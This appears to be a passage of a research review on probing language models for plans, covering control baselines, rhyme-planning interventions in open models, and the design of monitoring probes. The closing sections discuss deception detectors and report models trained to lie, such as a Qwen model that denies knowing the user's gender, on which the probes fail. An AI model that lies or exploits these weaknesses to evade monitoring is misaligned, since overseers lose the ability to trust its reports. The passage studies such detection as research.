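Both probes receive the baseline features B, but the first also receives the activation h, while the second receives a row of zeros in its place. In the example, the difference in their performance is 15 points. If Perf is the negative cross-entropy, this difference estimates the usable information that h adds to B. The corresponding Shannon quantity, I(h; y | x), is always zero because the text x determines h.

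Conditional probing can change conclusions about layers. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, subtracting a baseline probe's score suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that the information that faded was what the word alone reveals, while information from context lasted into much later layers. Dong and colleagues found response length harder to read in the last layers, but perhaps, similarly, only the cues that come directly from the prompt fade there.

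*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) emphasizes that usable information also depends on which variable is predicted from which. It may be easy to predict a response's length from an activation, even though nobody could predict the activation from the length.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize by giving it a task with nothing to discover. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, another early language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. A probe can get this right only by identifying each word and remembering its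 label. They then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the random one. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorizing, did not reliably help.

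To test whether a plan probe can memorize subjects, one could give each subject a random label, so that every prompt about whales counts as "long" and every prompt about bridges as "short". If the probe does well on new prompts about the same subjects, it can memorize them, and it might predict real lengths partly by remembering that history questions got long answers. Dong and colleagues' probes needed at most about 32 hidden units, which makes large-scale memorizing less likely, but the table shows that even 10 units can learn many arbitrary labels.

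Researchers disagree about what selectivity measures. Pimentel and colleagues object that it penalizes memorizing, a normal part of knowing a language, and recommend using the most accurate probe available. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained model, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. Low selectivity may simply mean that the activations make each word easy to identify.

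High selectivity isn't enough to show that a model holds a plan. A probe that has learned that requests for essays get long answers would be highly selective, since that rule doesn't help with random labels, but it could be guessing the length from the request. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, still presents high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property, which is too strong a claim for plans.

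### Description length

Hewitt and Liang had to choose a probe size that gave good selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead count the effort of learning as part of the score. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations h₁ to hₙ, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With a probe that they both have, this takes

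−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

bits, so better predictions make the message shorter. But Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, and the message has to cover its cost too.

The variational code counts the cost of the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)].

Alice and Bob agree on a distribution α over possible weights before training, and β is the distribution after training. The KL term measures how far β has moved from α, in bits. E is the average over weights θ drawn from β. A probe that needs many precisely tuned weights gets a long code even if its predictions are excellent.

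In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at a cost of log₂ K bits each when there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks).

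Suppose 1,000 responses, each long or short, are split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits to encode. With activations from model A, the probe then needs an average of 0.5 bits per label for the second block and 0.3 for the third, which gives 100 + 150 + 180 = 430 bits. With activations from model B, it needs 0.9 and then 0.3, which gives 100 + 270 + 180 = 550 bits. The probes predict the last block equally well, but the one for model A learned the pattern from far fewer examples.

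In ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random labels better. The variational code was longer for the random labels (267 kilobits) than for the parts of speech (163 kilobits), as expected. In the next layer, accuracy was 91.9% on random labels and 97.5% on parts of speech, and the code lengths were 470 and 85 kilobits. The online code gave similar results and needs only an ordinary probe trained on growing amounts of data. It also tends to give tighter estimates, according to earlier research cited in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

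The amount of training data a paragraph decoder needs could help show whether it is reading a plan or guessing. A decoder should need fewer examples to read a nearly finished plan than to learn what recipes usually contain. Plotting a ParaScope's score against the number of training paragraphs would show how quickly it learns. But a decoder can also learn text cues quickly, so the curve would need to be compared with one for a text-only predictor.

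### One prompt, many answers

When a model samples its tokens, the activation at the last prompt token is the same for every response to a given prompt, because the first random choice comes after it. This limits the accuracy of any probe at that token.

Suppose a story prompt leads to a dog in 50% of responses, a cat in 30% and a rabbit in 20%. The best possible probe always answers "dog" and is right half the time. Over many prompts, the highest achievable accuracy is

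ceiling = average over prompts x of the largest p(y | x).

This also limits what it can mean for a model to have a plan at the end of the prompt. If nearly every response features a rabbit, the choice may already be fixed. With a 50/30/20 split, nothing in the model determines the animal yet, although a process for choosing it may be in place. The opening words can then determine it, so that after "Her long ears twitched", most continuations will probably feature a rabbit. Researchers can track this change by generating many continuations from each point in a response and recalculating the ceiling. A probe score clearly above the ceiling points to a mistake, such as test examples in the training data.

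A ceiling estimated from only a few samples tends to be too high. If two animals are equally likely and the researcher draws two responses, both responses will show the same animal half the time. Averaged over many such pairs, the most common animal in each pair has a 75% share, though each animal's true share is 50%. Choosing the best guess from half of the samples and scoring it on the other half removes this upward bias, though the estimate can then be slightly low.

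Pochinkov and colleagues' regeneration baseline, in which Llama writes the paragraph again from the full context, is also a rough ceiling, because a second draw is usually a worse guess than the most likely answer. In the animal example, two draws agree with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, but always guessing "dog" succeeds with probability 0.5. The difference was probably smaller in their experiments, because they sampled at a low temperature of 0.3, which favours the most probable tokens. Regeneration scored 99% on subject match, so the true ceiling there can't be much higher, but it scored 79% on moderate detail, where the true ceiling could be noticeably higher.

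### A test for plans

These ideas can be combined into one procedure:

1. Choose prompts that leave the property open. "Write a story about a rabbit" gives the animal away, while "Write a story in which an animal gets lost" doesn't.
2. Sample each prompt repeatedly, for example 20 times, and estimate the ceiling.
3. Train on some subjects and test on others. Keep all responses to one prompt, and all paragraphs of one response, on the same side of the split.
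4. Train a text-only predictor on the same examples and with the same kind of probe, using features of the text in place of activations.
5. Repeat the original probe on activations from an untrained copy of the model.
6. Train a probe on the text features and activations together, and compare it with the text-only predictor and the ceiling.

Prompts are most useful when the model makes the same choice almost every time but a reader couldn't guess that choice. A text-only predictor then has little information to use, so if a probe succeeds, the choice is probably already present in the activations. If the prompt states the answer, the probe and the text-only predictor will score about the same whether or not the model has a plan.

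The hardest part is choosing how strong the text-only predictor should be. One that counts words is too weak, because it can't tell that "a few lines" and "keep it brief" are both requests for a short answer. A copy of the target model is too strong, because it can recompute the activations or write the answer itself. A reasonable compromise is to run the prompt through a different model of similar size and train the same kind of probe on its activations. If that probe predicts the target model's choices equally well, the original probe has probably learned how such texts tend to continue. But two models with similar training may also make the same choices, so equal accuracy would not prove that the target has no plan.

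The untrained copy shows how well a probe can do from vocabulary alone, which the genre probes apparently largely relied on. The text-only predictor is still needed because an untrained model can't extract the meaning of a request.

### A hypothetical result

Suppose that a text-only predictor matches the subject of the next paragraph 70% of the time, a probe that also receives activations does so 76% of the time, and the ceiling is 99%. The 70% is invented. The other two numbers are the subject-match scores of the ParaScope map and of regeneration, although the real map received only activations. The share of the remaining gap that the activations close is

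(76 − 70) / (99 − 70) = 6/29, or about 21%.

The meaning of the ParaScope result depends heavily on how well a text-only predictor would score, which Pochinkov and colleagues did not measure. Its 76% rate of matching the subject looks like strong evidence of a plan when compared with 4% for a blank prompt, but the activations account for only 6 points over this text-only predictor. If the predictor had scored 50%, the activations would have closed 26 points of a 49-point gap, or 53%. If it had scored 76%, they would have added nothing.

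The remaining 23 points could represent information in the activations that the probe can't read, information stored at other tokens, or choices the model makes only as it writes. The first 70 points don't show that the model lacks a plan, because it may have planned exactly what any reader would expect. A probe can't provide separate evidence of such a plan.

The test must also be large enough to distinguish a 6-point gap from chance. If each predictor were tested on a separate set of 100 paragraphs, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so chance could easily produce a gap that size. With 1,000 paragraphs each, the standard error would be about 2 points. Testing both predictors on the same paragraphs would usually reduce it further.

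### Which controls did the main studies run?

Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing and tested them on a second dataset for each task, which partly substitutes for testing on held-out subjects. They also kept shortened copies of a response in the same split as the original, so that no part of a test response appeared in the training data. They report no comparison with a trained text-only predictor or an untrained model. Because the model always chose the most probable token, each prompt had a single answer, and a predictor could in principle score 100%. The prompts left the choice of animal in a story fairly open, but the length of an answer can depend heavily on what the prompt asks for.

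They argue that simple statistical correlations can't explain their results, because the information emerges gradually through the layers instead of being present in the initial word vectors. But it would also emerge gradually if the model were only working out what the request means and the probe supplied the usual length for such a request, because recognizing that a prompt asks for a detailed essay takes several layers.

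Pochinkov and colleagues set a suitable standard, which is that a decoder should outperform baselines without access to the model's planning representations. Their baselines don't fully test this, because they include neither a trained text-only predictor nor an untrained model. The prompts also named some topics, which made a paragraph's subject much easier to predict than its details.

They suggest that using two different decoding methods helps rule out an entirely spurious result. Continuation ParaScope has no trained probe that could learn correlations from examples. However, the language model that continues the text can still guess a paragraph from its subject.

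The mutual-information pipeline of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoids supervised probes, but it doesn't compare the activations with a text-only predictor either.

More recently, Li and colleagues made the comparison with text directly for trained verbalizers, but their questions did not concern later text. Merzouk and colleagues' experiment on the length of answers to maths problems comes closest to the full procedure, because it had both a text-only predictor and repeated sampling to estimate the limit. The probe closed 8.2 tokens of the 15.7-token gap between the text-only predictor and that limit, or about half. That is much more than the 21% in the hypothetical example, but the text-only predictor used only the prompt's words and length. A predictor that understood the problems might have closed part of the same gap without the model's activations.

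## Does the model use the plan that a probe finds?

Even if a probe beats every text-only predictor, the model may not use the plan that the probe finds. Most researchers who have tested this by altering activations used rhyming couplets, because the last word of the first line largely determines the rhyme well before the model writes it. They agree that the end of the first line influences the rhyme, but disagree about how many models plan, mainly because they set different requirements for planning.

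### Rabbits and habits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic began this line of work in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but approximates the outputs of the model's MLPs. At the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit", two words that could end that line.

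Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku end the line with "habit" much more often. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the words before the rhyme also changed, from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was a powerful habit". Haiku had apparently used the planned word "rabbit" to choose the comparison that led up to it.

The Anthropic researchers also injected features from other poems. With a feature for "green" injected, Haiku followed a first line about falling raindrops with "And all the world is wet and green." *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the injected word appeared in 70% of lines across 25 poems, and that the injection worked only at the line break.

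Suppression is better evidence than injection because it removes something the model had computed, while a strong injection might force a word into the output of a model that doesn't normally plan. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some features, or Haiku may not always plan. Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Haiku's activations, so later researchers turned to open models.

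### Reading the rhyme at the line break

Ma and Rui studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Before testing couplets, they measured how far ahead a probe could predict exact words in general text, using 1,200 passages from the Pile that the largest model of each family had continued. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than the word-frequency baseline at any layer.

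The probe at the line break of a couplet did far better at a similar distance, so activations don't routinely reveal the word eight tokens ahead. But the couplet's rhyming word was also easier to predict, because only a few common words rhyme with "fright", and a reader could guess among them without seeing any activations.

Ma and Rui compared a probe at the line break with one trained on the first token of the second line, where the context contains the same text plus one more token. If the rhyme were equally available everywhere, the second probe should have done at least as well. In Gemma 3, the probe at the line break was better by 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and by 38 points at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the gap was compatible with zero up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest models. The larger models therefore concentrate information about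 the rhyme at the end of the first line.

### Swapping the rhyme

To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched activations between pairs of prompts that differ in one word. In one pair, the first line ends in "doom" in one prompt and "dread" in the other. A successful patch from the "dread" prompt into the "doom" prompt produced "when suddenly they heard a creaking bed".

They used five pairs of prompts and drew 20 completions for each. The table shows how often the output used the other prompt's rhyme when they swapped the activations of all layers at one position.

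| Model | Last word swapped | Line break swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes found information about the rhyme at the line break in all four models, but a swap there affected only Gemma 3 27B. The other three took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. None of the remaining ten models showed a clear effect at the line break either.

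Swapping activations one layer at a time shows how Gemma 3 27B differs. In the early layers, swapping the activation at the last word redirects the rhyme, but swapping it at the line break does not. Around layer 30 of 62, this reverses. By then the model has copied the rhyme information to the line break and uses that copy to write the second line, so swapping the last word's activation in later layers has little effect. Swaps at the line break had the largest effect at layer 33, where they redirected 63% of outputs (95% interval 48% to 78%). The rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

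The effect does not seem to depend on one method. Ma and Rui repeated the test with steering. Steering Gemma at the line break in layers 30 to 40 redirected 85% to 95% of its outputs. The two other large models still didn't respond to steering there.

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that copy the rhyme. Swapping the output of any single head did nothing measurable, so they ranked heads by how strongly the line break attends to the last word through them, and tested the top ones together in two steps:

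1. Run the "doom" prompt with only the last word's activation replaced by the one from "dread", and record what each head then writes to the line break.
2. Run the unchanged "doom" prompt and insert those recorded outputs at the line break for the chosen heads.

Any effect on the rhyme must have passed from the last word, through those heads, to the line break. The top five heads redirected 57% of outputs, which is 90% of the 63% that the whole activation redirected. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. A simpler swap of the same five heads redirected 46%, or 73% of the full effect. With only five pairs of prompts, the difference between 46% and 57% could be chance, so the exact share is uncertain, but a few heads clearly do most of the copying.

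The prompts in Ma and Rui's examples already include the opening of the second line, such as "when suddenly they", so the experiment can't show whether a new rhyme would have changed how the line begins. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that patched information may influence the model in ways that the same information doesn't when the model produces it normally.

### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues concluded that planning is much more common. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the same three families and Gemma 2. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes and used 85 of them to calculate steering vectors. To steer from "-ick" to "-ain", they added 1.5 times the difference between the two rhymes' average activations at a single token.

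Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Except in the models that rhymed worst, it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the right one. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues' results agree with Ma and Rui's for Gemma 3 27B and the Qwen3 and Llama models. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between models, because steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B but not in the larger Gemma 3 12B.

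The last word of the second line could change even if the rhyme had no effect on the words before it. Maar and colleagues therefore tested whether the rest of the line leads up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word, leaving for example "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model add a word. If it writes "trick" more often than chance would predict, the rest of the line leads up to that rhyme. All 23 models passed this test, and lines written under steering led up to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines did to the original one.

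This shows that the rhyme affects words before the last one, but not how much earlier. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carry the rhyme into the second line, and they usually make a difference only towards its end. Maar and colleagues measured their importance by the difference in score between the steered and unsteered continuations. In one couplet, steering raised this difference from −2.6 to 5.48. Changing only the two heads raised it to 4.61, so they account for

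(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 7.21 / 8.08, or 89%

of the effect. In the other three couplets, the share was 59% to 93%.

Maar and colleagues also blocked attention to particular tokens in Gemma 3 27B. The model could still rhyme well when they blocked either the last word or the line break, but not when they blocked both. The swaps show that changing the line break is enough to redirect the rhyme, but the model can evidently rhyme without it. Attention weights must add up to 1, so blocking the line break shifts weight to other tokens, and the heads may then get the rhyme from the last word.

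The open models seem to plan a sound more than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues steered towards one of the rhyming words "light" and "night", the probability of that word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Steering towards a whole family of rhymes had a stronger effect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the features represented individual words.

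### Steering an answer

Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on questions whose answers start with different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". They steered the models at the end of the question, using the average difference in activations between questions about the two nouns. In all 23 models, steering shifted the articles to suit the new noun, but the noun itself appeared much less often than in answers to questions written for it.

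The steering vector may carry a plan for the answer, but it may also change how the model represents the question. An activation from a question about hearts contains information about blood and pumping as well as any planned answer. If steering makes the model process the question as one about the heart, the model can output "a" without having planned "heart".

They used a more careful control with questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" Gemma 3 27B normally answers "there are 3". Steering towards the answer 1 made it write "is" in 93% of completions for this question and "1" in 58%. When they wrote "is" into the text themselves, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb. But averaged over all ten test questions, steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time. If the question about keys was one of the ten, it accounts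 for nearly all of that average.

### Working backwards from a word

Hanna and Ameisen set out two conditions for planning. Forward planning requires an internal representation of a later word that causes the model to write that word. Backward planning requires the same representation to cause the model to write earlier words that suit the later one. Suppose a model has a representation of "Austin" as it reads "The capital of Texas". Removing that representation might stop the model from writing "Austin", but the word "is" before it doesn't depend on which city comes next, so this would not be backward planning.

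One study used transcoders to examine Qwen3 models on 458 descriptions, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" when needed. Suppressing the transcoder features for "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, but boosting random features didn't help.

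The small models failed even though they could work out the answer. In a similar test with numbers, they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb, so they weren't using the number to choose the verb. The tests cover a very short distance, however, because the planned word comes right after the word that has to agree with it.

Hanna and Ameisen found a different result with couplets. They gave the models 985 first lines and had them write the second, and Qwen3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually started the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made it attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Activating these features early made the larger models rhyme more than two tokens too soon, and suppressing them reduced rhyming to below 20% on couplets that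 the models had previously rhymed correctly.

Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and boosted those of another rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the original and steered lines and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for each, so the earlier words in the steered line did not make that rhyme noticeably more likely than those in the original.

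They also looked for planning over short phrases. In about 100 story openings per model, they boosted features that lead to a particular word, such as "night". A continuation counted as a success if it contained the word, remained coherent and adapted the preceding words, as in "She saw a cat in the night". Even the largest model met all three conditions in only 10% of cases.

### Why the counts differ

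| Study | Requirement | Models that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | Changing the line break redirects the rhyme | Gemma 3 27B, out of 14 |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering the end of the first line changes the rhyme and the words before it | All 23 |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A feature causes a later word and earlier words that suit it | Qwen3 14B for "an", with early signs in smaller models; no strong case for couplets |

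Much of the disagreement is about whether steering at the last word of the first line can reveal a plan. Maar and colleagues hold that it can. But the activation at "fright" has to represent the word "fright", and changing it may only change the model's record of the line. A model that looks up the rhyme when it has to produce the rhyming word, as Qwen3 appears to, would respond in the same way without having planned that word in advance. The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own, so the model must have added any information about the rhyme found there.

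The two tests on earlier words measure different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Maar and colleagues compare how often a line leads to its own rhyme with how often it would do so by chance. This comparison can detect a small amount of preparation. Hanna and Ameisen compare two lines while still steering the model strongly towards the new rhyme. The steering may be enough to produce that rhyme after either line, which would hide a small difference between them. Both results fit models that adjust the last few words of a line but don't build the whole line around its ending.

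The position of a successful edit can also be misleading. Jacopin injected rhyme features into Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and found that they worked at only one token, as in Haiku. In one prompt, injecting "around" raised its probability from near zero to 46%. But that token was the last one in the prompt, so the edit boosted "around" just before the model would write it, which is weak evidence of planning. In a revision of July 2026, Jacopin adds that the line break has no causal effect in these models. He also reports that six simpler methods, including steering, failed to change the rhyme. Since steering worked for Maar and colleagues in models of similar size, this failure probably depends on his set-up.

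### An animal in a story

Dong and colleagues trained probes that predict which animal a model will introduce into a story. Hanna and Ameisen responded with the experiment that comes closest to a causal test of a whole-response probe. They first trained similar probes on Llama 3 8B, which reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7, close to the original results. They then took two prompts that led to different animals and replaced the activations at every layer for the last token of one prompt with those from the other.

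The story took the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested, and usually the original animal didn't change, even though the swap guaranteed that the story started with the other prompt's first token. So the information that the probe found at that position mostly didn't determine the choice of animal. The model could still read the rest of its own prompt, including the first sentence of the story, so the experiment doesn't rule out a plan spread over those tokens. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that the stories gave little sign of preparation. For example, one introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

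### Editing a paragraph

Nobody appears to have published a test in which researchers edit the decoded content of an upcoming paragraph or outline and check whether the model writes the edited version. The layer tests by Pochinkov and colleagues changed what Gemma wrote from an empty prompt, but they didn't edit a plan in its original context. Edits to NLA descriptions and swaps with the Jacobian lens have changed rhymes or single answers.

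Suppose a model is asked for an article on managing migraine. It almost always writes about stress, then sleep, then food, although the prompt mentions none of them. A decoder applied to the activations at the end of the prompt recovers all three topics. The experimenter changes "sleep" to "exercise" in those activations and leaves the rest alone. If the model uses this outline, it should now write about stress, then exercise, then food.

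The edit is harder than it sounds. The outline decoder predicts the SONAR vector Wx + b from activations x. To change the prediction by d, the difference between the vectors of the two outlines, the experimenter needs a change δ for which Wδ = d. Since the map has far more inputs than outputs, infinitely many changes qualify. If the rows of W are independent, the smallest is

δ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹d.

Suppose a decoder maps two inputs to one output with W = (1, 1), and the desired change in its prediction is 2. The formula gives δ = (1, 1), but (2, 0) and (0, 2) also change the prediction by 2. If the model uses only the first input, adding (0, 2) changes the prediction as desired but leaves the article as it was. An edit that changes the decoded outline therefore doesn't show that the model uses that outline unless the text changes too.

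The experimenter could also make the edit without inverting the map. One way is to use the average difference in activations between prompts that lead to articles with sleep in second place and prompts that lead to articles with exercise there, as Maar and colleagues did for rhymes, though this would include anything else that differs between the prompts. Another is to edit an NLA description. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes interventions that replace one word in a network's stored encoding of a list or sentence. Editing an outline would require the same control over one item, but those interventions were on text the network had already read.

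Editing at the end of the prompt is a better test than editing at the blank line before the section. An edit at the blank line could simply make "Exercise" the first word, and any fluent model would then continue on that subject. An edit at the end of the prompt has to last through a whole section about stress before it can affect the later section. If the introduction now promises advice on exercise, that may also be evidence of backward planning.

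Even then, the edit could affect the later section only through the text the model has already written. If the introduction mentions exercise, the model may write about exercise later because it can read the introduction. To test this, the experimenter can give an unedited model the introduction that the edited model wrote. If the unedited model goes on to write about exercise just as often, the text is enough to explain the later section. The control in which Maar and colleagues wrote "is" into the answer follows the same logic.

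The score should count an article as a success only if it contains the new section, reads fluently and preserves everything else. Suppose 55 of 100 edited articles discuss exercise in second place. Of these, 45 are fluent, and 36 of the 45 also keep the other sections. Adding a random vector of the same size gives 4 successes. The effect of the edit is then

36% − 4% = 32 percentage points.

The edit may not have caused all of the losses. If the model keeps the sections on stress and food only 80% of the time when it writes the articles again without an edit, 45 × 0.8 = 36 articles would be expected to keep them. Graders shouldn't know which articles come from edited runs, and the experimenter should set the threshold for success in advance so that a weak effect isn't reported as a success. For example, *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a transplant of a model's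 entire latent (unwritten) reasoning as effective "plan transfer", but its results table shows that only 2.5% of answers flipped.

If the text doesn't change, the experimenter has to find out why. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) separates the effect of an edit into three factors: the capacity of the edited representation to change the output, the responsiveness of the concept, and alignment. In the migraine example, an edit that barely affects any of the model's token probabilities may be too weak or in a place that later tokens don't attend to. An edit that changes them a lot without making exercise more likely probably points in the wrong direction. The experimenter should also repeat the edit over the whole prompt, in case the outline is spread over several tokens.

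An outline edit could also fail even if the model uses the plan, because by the time of the edit the prompt or the article so far already points strongly to sleep. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted text that favoured an agent's second choice of action. This always changed the preferred action when the agent gave its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, but only 62.5% of the time at 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases. Repeating the edit on prompts that leave the second section more open would show whether this explains the failure.

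## When is a narrow probe better than a broad one, and how can they be combined?

A probe is useful for monitoring if it correctly predicts what a model will write, whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. The main reason to use a narrow probe is that it can raise fewer false alarms, while the main reason to use a broad one is that it can reveal plans nobody thought to look for.

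### Alarms about a rare plan

Suppose a publisher wants to predict whether an article its model is about to write will contain a hidden advertisement. The figures in this example are invented. One article in 1,000 contains a hidden advertisement. A narrow probe for such advertisements detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other articles. A broad method decodes a description of the coming article and has a second model check the description for anything suspicious. This method detects 95% of the advertisements and wrongly flags 5% of the other articles.

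Recall, the share of target articles found, is 90% for the narrow probe and 95% for the broad method. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, also depends on how rare the target is:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of articles that contain an advertisement, r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate. The narrow probe finds 90 advertisements and raises about 100 false alarms, so its precision is 47%. The broad method finds 95 but raises 4,995 false alarms, so its precision is about 2%. For each advertisement found, a reviewer would have to read about two flagged articles from the narrow probe and 54 from the broad method.

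The publisher could also run the broad method first and apply the narrow probe only to the articles it flags. If the two methods' errors are independent, 90% of the 95 advertisements (85.5) pass both checks, along with 0.1% of the 4,995 false alarms (about 5). Precision rises to 94%, while recall falls to 85.5%. Running the narrow probe first gives the same results but takes less computation, because the broad method then has to decode only about 190 articles instead of 100,000.

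In practice, the errors are often not independent. An honest review of a new phone resembles a hidden advertisement for one, so both methods may well flag it. If the broad method flags half of the narrow probe's 100 false alarms instead of 5%, precision is 63%. If it flags all of them, precision is 46%, slightly lower than with the narrow probe alone.

Two detectors can raise the same false alarms because both err more often on the same kind of prompt, as happened with the Gemini detectors that Kramár and colleagues tested. Their selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions that resemble requests for a cyberattack, such as how a past data breach happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the prompts from their text, wrongly flagged 0.3% and 14.1%. Suppose that 2% of harmless prompts are questions of this kind, and that the two detectors' errors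 are independent within each kind of prompt. Both would then wrongly flag about 210 of every million harmless prompts, compared with the 47 predicted by multiplying their overall false alarm rates.

### Plans that nobody foresaw

A detector's coverage of unforeseen plans is its recall on kinds of plan that nobody named when building it. Suppose the publisher cares about any hidden agenda. Of the 100 articles that have one, 30 contain an advertisement and the other 70 disparage a rival firm or push a political view. The narrow probe still finds 90% of the advertisements but only 10% of the rest, or 27 + 7 = 34 articles. Its recall is therefore 34%, and its precision falls to 25%. If the broad method still detects 95% of every kind, it finds 66 or 67 of the 70 unforeseen cases.

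Requiring both methods to agree would lose this advantage, because the combination can't find anything the narrow probe misses. Flagging an article when either method detects something keeps the coverage but brings back about 5,000 false alarms.

One compromise is to treat as urgent any article that both methods flag, and have people read a random sample of those that only the broad method flags. If they read 250 of these roughly 5,050 articles, they should find about three with an unforeseen agenda. Once they have collected enough articles that attack rival firms, they can train a narrow probe to detect such articles. They can then use the broad method to discover new kinds of plan and narrow probes for routine monitoring.

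### One deception probe or many?

Deception is a useful test case because researchers have tried both general and specialized probes for it. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on unfinished statements such as "The blue whale is the", each preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Each statement stops before it becomes true or false, so the probe has to learn the difference the instruction makes. In this respect it resembles a probe for plans, although it may only detect that the prompt mentions deception.

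In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated work that had reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a false alarm rate of 1%. They found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, this correction would lower precision only from about 9% to 7%, because false alarms greatly outnumber correct alarms in both cases.

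Cooney and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to lie. One version of Qwen, for example, identifies the user as female in its private reasoning and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.52 on the trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that the probe flags and the share of honest responses that it leaves unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

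Part of this fall probably comes from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary responses to instructions and which no longer suited the new models. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to rank lies above honest responses. The kind of lie was also apparently too different from the probe's training examples. Training the models to lie doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the probe also did poorly when prompts told models without that training to keep the same secret about gender.

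The training contrast can affect a probe in unexpected ways. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes another probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, built from the difference between answering "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?" They used the opposite direction from the one expected because it gave better results. A probe that works better in reverse may well detect something other than what its designers intended.

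Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tried specialized probes. They kept the unfinished statements but wrote a separate pair of instructions for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as exaggeration, concealment and forgery. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of responses from Gemma 2 9B:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
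| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best specialized probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe using the same data they scored it on. In a fairer test, they had the model produce artificial examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the three best probes in only 8. Choosing a probe in advance to match the kind of deception therefore helps, but not reliably.

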